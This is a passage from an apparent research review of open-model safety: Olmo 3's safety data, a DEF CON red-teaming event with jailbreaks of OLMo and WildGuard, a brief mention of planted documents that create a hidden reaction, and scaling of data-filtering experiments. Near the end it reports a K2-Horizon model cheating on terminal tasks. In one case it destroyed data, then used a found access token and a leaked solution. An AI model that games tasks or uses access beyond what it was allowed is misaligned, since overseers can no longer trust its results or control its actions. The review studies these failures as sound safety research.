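| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 48% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 55% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 67% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 76% |

OLMo models evidently have much of this proxy knowledge, and the larger and newer ones have more. This is expected because the main safety filters for Dolma 3 do not target such knowledge, and post-training mostly teaches a model when to refuse. These questions are harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse them, and a high score does not show that it would help with a dangerous request.

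A single score for all three fields also doesn't show how much a model knows about each. More than half of the full benchmark is about computer security, so a model could know a lot about hacking and little about pathogens and still get a middling score. None of the ten tests requires a model to carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer or planning a laboratory procedure from start to finish, so they provide no evidence of how much OLMo would help someone do either.

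### The open safety data

Three public datasets supply nearly all of the safety examples in Olmo 3's post-training. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, including harmful requests, questions with false premises, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. WildGuardMix contains the labelled requests and answers used to train WildGuard. WildJailbreak pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, some written plainly and some in the style of jailbreaks, so that a model learns to respond to a request's content rather than its style.

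Together they make up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts (5%) used in the Instruct models' supervised fine-tuning and about 27,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs (10%).

To decide on its training mix, Ai2 ran small experiments on how each type of data affected a model's abilities. For the Instruct recipe, it added up to 100,000 examples of one type at a time to a base set and averaged the model's scores on eight ability tests. Safety examples lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, the largest drop among the eight types of data tried, mostly because the model got worse at programming and following instructions. In the same kind of experiment for the Think models, safety examples raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. Safety data did not consistently lower the scores, and Ai2 included it in both recipes.

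Comparisons with other developers' models are weaker because Olmo 3's training data is closely connected to the tests. Two of the six tests come from the same projects as two of the training datasets, so Olmo 3 was trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped heavily with test questions, but the remaining examples still resemble them. WildGuard also labels every answer, and OLMo was trained on data built around WildGuard's definition of a refusal.

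StrongReject offers a partial check on the average, since Ai2 held it out during development and a different classifier scores it. The 7B Instruct model scores 88.1 on it, and Qwen 3 8B scores 83.5. That gap of about 5 points is half as large as the gap in the average and much smaller than the gap on harmful WildJailbreak prompts, where OLMo refused 69.1% and Qwen 21.2%. OLMo's advantage is probably real but smaller than the average suggests.

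### Hackers test OLMo at DEF CON

In August 2024, Ai2 opened OLMo and WildGuard to public testing at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event from the organisers' perspective in *To Err is AI*. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports, and a panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

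To earn a bounty, a participant had to show that the system behaved differently from its published documentation. The panel also asked whether the problem was important and whether the evidence supported it. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they demonstrated a single failure of a known type.

The panel insisted on this distinction because a language model's answers vary and some failures are expected. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, as documented, a hacker who tries 200 should find about four that work. But if the model answers 30 out of 100 harmful requests on one subject, the documentation is wrong about that subject, and the developer has something specific to correct or disclose. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not make an occasional failure look systematic by submitting only the attempts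 that succeeded.

Many of the hackers came from computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, and the rule frustrated them. The panel responded by paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. It then received so many single jailbreaks that it stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, who had started with single prompts, later documented systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

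While reviewing the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard in a more permissive way than intended. When WildGuard flagged a problem, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have inserted a fixed refusal. OLMo therefore still generated the final response, which made the system more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Participants were not told how the two models were connected. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the performance of the whole system, since a small change in how its parts are connected can make it less safe even if neither model changes.

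Another participant, a policy researcher, ignored the safeguards and tested a use that the documentation seemed to allow. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Other Ai2 documents already excluded this use, but the participants had not received them. The panel amended the event's documentation to exclude it as well.

The panel also had to decide what counts as harm. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on why somebody asks, and some material that is illegal in one country is celebrated in another. Some reports needed specialists, for instance to establish whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers consider prohibiting a use of their model if they cannot judge reports about it.

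The 200 reports are weak evidence of how often OLMo fails, because participants were looking for failures and the organisers had deliberately claimed more in the documentation than any model could deliver. The event was most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to test for, including the fault in the event's own setup.

### Independent evaluations

MLCommons graded OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct and fourteen other systems on a benchmark covering twelve hazards, from violent crime to legal and medical advice without a disclaimer. OLMo was the only system to receive "Poor", the lowest of five grades, which means it gave more than three times as many unacceptable answers as a reference based on the two safest small open-weight models. MLCommons lists no moderation model for either OLMo or Gemma 2 9B, yet Gemma received "Very Good", so the lack of moderation is unlikely to fully explain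 OLMo's grade.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed independent test of Olmo 3. It tested twelve versions of the 7B model with prompts from two collections of unsafe requests, MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and SORRY-Bench. The table gives the share of final answers that provided harmful help.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
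|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Three large commercial models | 3.4–5.5% | 2.5–4.3% |
| Three small Qwen 2.5 and Llama assistants | 5.7–19.3% | 10.8–21.8% |

The final Instruct model is about as safe as the commercial models on SORRY-Bench but clearly less safe on AILuminate, where its unsafe rate doubled after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning raised the AILuminate rate in both the Instruct and the Think model, much as it did in OLMo 2, where Goodfire traced unsafe behaviour to the preference data. However, the Think model's average on Ai2's own safety tests improved at every stage. Four of Ai2's six tests consist mainly of jailbreaks, while AILuminate imitates users with little or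 moderate expertise, so the results could both be right if the model became harder to trick but more willing to answer plain harmful requests.

A rambling or irrelevant continuation also counts as safe, so the base model did not necessarily refuse the other 60% or so of the requests. Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 55.7% on SORRY-Bench for a version that Ai2 had trained directly from the base model with rewards for general chat. This version had probably learned to give useful answers without learning when to withhold them.

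The Think and Instruct models were trained on different data, so comparing them cannot show that reasoning made Think less safe. Qwen 3 allows a better-controlled test because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the difference in the largest model could be due to chance. Latif and colleagues collected one answer per prompt in these tests and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answers, without human validation.

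A model that rarely gives unsafe answers may still give them more often with some prompts. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that harmless material elsewhere in the prompt could weaken refusals in the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B. The material made no significant difference after preference tuning or in the final Instruct model. Preference tuning may make refusals less dependent on context, even where it makes them somewhat rarer.

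*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined a weakness that none of these tests cover, in how Olmo 3 judges the quality of a source. Over post-training, the model's score for distinguishing coherent from incoherent descriptions of a study's methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Its score for distinguishing genuine from fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, where zero means that the model makes no distinction. An assistant with this flaw could refuse every harmful request and still pass on invented figures to someone who relies on it for research.

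## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

Most of the controlled pretraining experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers who might act on the results often train much larger models on far more text and turn them into agents that use tools. Whether a small experiment is useful to them depends partly on which feature of its result must also hold in their models.

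### Direction, size and ranking

The direction of an effect holds if a change to the data that makes a small model safer also makes a large one safer. Its size holds if the large model improves by about as much. A ranking of two datasets holds if the one that is better for the small model is also better for the large one. In this invented example, researchers train a small and a large model on three versions of a corpus and measure how often each model gives a harmful answer.

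| Training data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 20% |
| Filter A | 30% | 18% |
| Filter B | 34% | 12% |

Both filters make both models safer, but filter A prevents 10 points of harm in the small model and only 2 in the large one, and the ranking of the two filters reverses. A developer who relied on the small experiment would have been right about whether to filter but would have picked the worse filter. To weigh the benefit of filtering against the useful text it discards, a developer would also need to know the size of the benefit in the large model.

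### What the experiments cost

Researchers use small models because training costs rise steeply with size. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B Think took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on 1,024 H100 graphics processors. They put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. The table applies the same price to two of the experiments described earlier.

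| Training run | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1B model, 20 to 26 billion tokens (toxic text) | Under 192 | Under $400 |
| 6.9B model, 550 billion tokens (hazardous knowledge, text about AI) | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, all stages | About 1.4 million | $2.75 million |

The Olmo figure counts the whole cluster for the whole period, although some stages used only part of the cluster. It leaves out the work of developing the recipe, which Ai2 did on models with 7B parameters or fewer.

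Li, Chen and colleagues tested six amounts of toxic text with two random seeds each. Their twelve runs would cost less than $5,000 at this price. The same runs would cost about $480,000 with 6.9B models and $33 million with models like Olmo 3 32B. Large experiments therefore compare only a few datasets and usually train one model on each, as Tice and colleagues did.

A single run per dataset makes small effects hard to detect. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that, for models with 1 billion parameters, scores from repeated runs on the same data can have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most ability tests. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With three runs per dataset, a gap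 of about 3.2 points between the averages would be enough. Safety scores may vary more or less than ability scores, and an experiment with one run per dataset cannot measure that variation.

The budget for twelve 6.9B runs would cover more than 1,200 of the 1B runs. A sensible plan is to try many datasets and seeds on small models, then repeat the most important comparison on a larger one. This plan works only if the effect can appear in small models.

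### Measuring abilities that have barely appeared

Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams. If a model trained on unfiltered data already scores at chance, filtering the data cannot lower its score, so the experiment can't show whether the filter works. Rathi and Radford had this problem when they tested medical knowledge. Below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models were too weak for the scores on question tests to be meaningful. At 1.8 billion, they still had to train on web pages selected for educational content to get a usable baseline.

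Researchers get around this with continuous measures, which detect changes too small to alter the model's final choice. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and a wrong one 40%. If better data triples the right answer's probability to 15%, the model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same, but a continuous measure shows the improvement.

For its small models, Ai2 uses a measure called bits per byte:

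bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

A ten-letter answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits divided by 10 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If filtering lowers the probability to 1 in 32,768, the score rises to 1.5. A model that has learned more about a subject usually has a lower score.

The probability of an answer is a less direct measure than an exam, because it also depends on whether the model knows the vocabulary. Magnusson and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, and found that at small scales this total predicted later accuracy about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. They suggest that the total may show whether a model has been exposed to the subject. Exposure is a useful sign for a developer choosing general training data, but it is ambiguous for a safety researcher,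 since a filter can make a model worse at predicting pathogen names without removing any ability the model would have had.

This ambiguity affects the best evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford measured the trend in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters using loss on medical text. They could test models with medical questions only at the top of that range. Their answers confirm that the largest filtered models knew little medicine, but do not show that filtering's effect on usable knowledge grew with model size.

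### How often small runs pick the better dataset

Developers already rely on small models to choose data. To set the proportions of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, Ai2 trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mix, and fitted formulas that predict the score on each task from the proportions. Nobody trained a 32B model on the rejected mixes, so Olmo 3's good results do not prove that this method found the best mix.

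Magnusson and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, built DataDecide to provide the missing comparison at a smaller scale. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The datasets included C4, Dolma with and without sources such as Reddit, and web collections with different quality filters. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours.

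The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the dataset that did better in small models also did better in the 1B models, averaged over three seeds. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. On the average of ten ability tests, results from 150-million-parameter models matched the 1B results for about 80% of pairs.

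Rankings were much easier to predict on some tests than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, predicting them took about 100,000 times less compute than the 1B models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained copies of the 1B models themselves. Rankings were more predictable on tests where scores differed widely between datasets or varied little between random seeds.

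Continuous measures helped most on tests that small models fail outright. On two programming tests, ranking small models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. Close to full scale, the advantage disappeared and ordinary accuracy became the better predictor.

In principle, researchers could do better by following a trend across several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues fitted this curve for each dataset, where C is the compute used in training:

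L(C) = A / C^α + E

L is the loss on the correct answers, E is the level it approaches with unlimited compute, and A and α determine how far above that level it starts and how fast it falls. A second curve converts loss into accuracy. A dataset can have the lower loss in small models but the higher loss in large ones if its E is higher. The curves can predict this crossover, which a ranking at one size would miss. However, none of the eight versions of this method that the team tried led to better choices of dataset, for the same compute, than ranking the datasets at one size. The observed trends often crossed, but the team could not always distinguish a real crossover from noise.

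Another developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, puts more trust in such predictions. For its K2-Horizon models, the successors to K2-V2, the team chose its data mix by the scores it predicted at full scale instead of those it measured in small runs, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). This led to a mix with a large share of web text, whereas the small runs alone presumably favoured a different mix.

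DataDecide measures ability, and none of its ten main tests involves refusals, toxic text or hazardous knowledge. Effects on safety may be harder to predict than the difference between a typical pair of datasets, because safety experiments often change only a small part of the corpus, which can leave the two scores close together. The study also stops at 1 billion parameters. Its 1B models use about 44 times the compute of its 150M models, while the largest K2-Horizon model uses roughly 3,000 times the compute of the 1B models. With continuous measures, results on some tests were predictable across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but only among models of up to 1 billion parameters.

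The DataDecide models are public, so safety researchers could run toxicity tests on all of them without pretraining anything. They could then measure how often toxicity scores from small models correctly predict which of two datasets produces the more toxic 1B model. Since these are base models, the results would not cover toxicity after post-training.

### Effects tested at more than one size

A few of the safety studies described earlier trained models of several sizes, or have a counterpart at another size.

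| Effect | Sizes | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical text raises loss on medicine (Rathi and Radford) | 61M to 1.8B | The effect grew |
| Removing viral proteins makes them harder to predict (Maiwald and colleagues) | Up to 3B | The effect grew |
| Unlearning blocks answers but leaves the facts in the model (Krishnan and colleagues) | 20M to 210M | The effect grew |
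| Comments about values work better from the start of pretraining (Minder and colleagues) | 1.7B and 3B | The advantage on moral dilemmas rose from about 4 points to 19 |
| A few hundred planted documents create a hidden reaction (Anthropic and others) | Several | The number needed hardly changed |
| Forget sets built from search results stop a model reciting songs and books (Jha and colleagues) | 7B and 32B | Passages removed rose from 1–2% to 43–45% |
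| Documents about AI behaviour change a model's choices (Tice and colleagues, then OpenAI) | 6.9B and about the size of o4-mini | The gap narrowed on the original questions and vanished on average in agentic tests |

The first five rows are the main support for relying on small experiments, since the effects kept their direction in larger models and usually became stronger. A plausible explanation for the filtering results is that a larger model learns more from each document, so removing documents affects it more. Training can also be very regular across sizes. Four K2-Horizon models, spanning nearly a tenfold range in size, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves had almost the same shape once the team put them on a common scale. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate loss from small models to large ones, but a model's loss does not determine whether it refuses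 a request.

The last two rows show that a small experiment can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate an effect. Testing the search-based forget sets only on the 7B model would have led them to conclude that the sets did nothing, and seeing only the 6.9B results for documents about AI would have led them to expect too large an effect from those documents in a stronger model.

None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of size. Minder and colleagues' larger model was also trained on five times as much text as the smaller one. OpenAI's model had different earlier training and post-training from Tice and colleagues' and was given mostly different tests, so its size may have had little to do with the weaker result. Several prominent findings come from models of a single size, including the benefit of including 10% toxic text in the training data and the resistance to relearning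 that *Deep Ignorance* found in models trained on filtered data.

The amount of training text can matter as much as the number of parameters. Rathi and Radford trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 6.9B models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on about 80. The 7B K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000, or about 40 times as much text as a *Deep Ignorance* model of almost the same size. A filter with the same error rate would let through about 40 times as many hazardous documents from the larger corpus. If the number of these documents matters more than their share of the corpus, as it did with the planted documents, a filter that was good enough in the small experiment could fail on the larger corpus even if the model stayed the same size.

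### What small experiments leave out

Some dangers depend on abilities that the tested models did not have, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the results hold for large models. The *Deep Ignorance* models, for instance, had no training in reasoning, so their failure to reconstruct the missing knowledge is weak evidence about a model that can work on a problem for hours. Progress in AI agents also made O'Brien more critical of filtering.

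A small model can reason well if it is trained for long enough. The 7B K2-Horizon model answers 75.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and fixes 72.4% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Researchers could therefore use a model of this size to test whether a capable reasoner rebuilds knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. They would need to repeat K2-Horizon's pretraining on filtered text and use the released model as the control. Judging by the 6.9B runs, that would take about 800,000 H100-hours, or $1.6 million at Ai2's price. They would also have to filter the roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text the K2-Horizon team produced for pretraining, because the models that generated it may have been trained on the material the filter is meant to remove.

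The effects of pretraining data may also not survive long post-training. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived further training on 728 million tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining, then reinforcement learning, then supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens. The fine-tuning alone used about 450 times as many tokens as Tice and colleagues' check. A tendency from pretraining might survive that much training, but their result gives little reason to expect it to.

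Post-training can also change safety by more than many data experiments do. Olmo 3 32B Think's safety average rose by almost 15 points when extra reinforcement learning turned it into Olmo 3.1. That training ran for 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 H100-hours, which is enough compute for more than five complete 6.9B pretraining runs. An experiment that ends with a base model or a brief round of fine-tuning would miss a change of this kind.

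In tests of agents, a model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. The K2-Horizon team gave all six of its models harmful tasks to carry out with tools. On tasks that involved using websites, the 0.9B model gave no usable help 90% of the time, compared with 65% for the 375B model. The team suspects that the small model often just failed to operate the website. Across all the harmful tasks, the 32B and 375B models gave no usable help in 59.1% and 58.3% of cases. But the 32B model completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 86.0% for the larger one, so some of its apparent safety was also due to lack of skill. A researcher who tests a data filter on agents of several sizes therefore has to measure success on harmless tasks too, or they may credit the filter for failures it didn't cause.

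In ordinary chat, the K2-Horizon models' scores for refusing plainly harmful requests rose with model size, from 0.873 to 0.976. This skill carried over only partly to actions. When asked directly to run malicious code, even the best model avoided giving usable help only 30.8% of the time. The team concludes that safety in agents behaved as "a recipe property rather than a scale property". The comparison supports this only loosely, because post-training recipes differed between sizes and some categories had few tasks. Still, the results suggest that chat refusal scores in a data experiment may not predict what the same model does with a terminal.

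### How far the largest fully open models are from the strongest

MBZUAI (2026) called K2-Horizon the largest fully open release in history when it launched the models on 3 September 2026. Marin's 535B model, which finished pretraining two months later, has more total parameters but uses the same number for each token, 23 billion. K2-Horizon comes with 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. For the later stages, the team published the programs that produced the data, so others can regenerate it. But where a language model wrote the text, a second run would produce different wording, which limits exact searches for the text K2-Horizon was trained on.

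The gap between the 375B model and leading closed models depends on the test. The table compares them using results from *K2-Horizon* and the model's documentation, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*.

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3% | 91.1% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 70.2% | 80.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
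| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6% | 22.9% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| MathErrataBench (errors in mathematics papers) | 35.7% | 77.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| MathErrataBench, serious errors only | 55.3% | 95.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 375B model is close on established exams but far behind on research problems. The gap on MathErrataBench is somewhat inflated, because the test does not penalise false alarms and GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 errors per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. Claude Opus 5.5, which did not have this advantage, still found 53.8% of the errors.

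The 375B model is capable enough for researchers to study some kinds of misbehaviour that smaller fully open models could hardly show. The team gave it 89 terminal tasks, with eight attempts at each, and it passed 500 of the 712 attempts. A judging model classified 24 of those passes, spread across 10 tasks, as cheating. In one attempt, the model accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token on the machine, found the task's published solution on the internet and used it to finish.

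The team has already traced a harmless habit of the same model to its training data. When the terminal stopped responding, early versions often kept repeating the same commands, while the final version waited. In the terminal examples from the last part of midtraining, the agent waited in none of the 446 turns that followed unchanged output. In the later fine-tuning examples for this kind of terminal, it waited in 70.1% of such turns. Researchers could search the same data for examples of agents using leaked answers, then repeat the fine-tuning without those examples to see whether the cheating declines.

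Experiments on what a model learned in pretraining are much harder at this size. Pretraining the 375B model again without some of the text would take nearly 2 million H100-hours, or almost $4 million, by the same rough calculation. Training one of its checkpoints further on added text costs far less. Independent researchers will therefore probably learn how adding safety documents affects large models well before they learn how removing hazardous text does.

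Other questions can't be answered with fully open models alone, however much researchers spend. The K2-Horizon team did not test whether its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or whether they deceive people. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the 375B model has a dangerous ability that filtering could have prevented. Even if it does, a copy trained on filtered data might fail to work out the missing knowledge only because it is worse at science than GPT-6 Astra. The same applies to deception that requires long planning or a good understanding of how people monitor the model. To find out whether training data affects these abilities in the strongest models, researchers need those models' training data and enough compute to use it, and for now only the companies that built the models have both.
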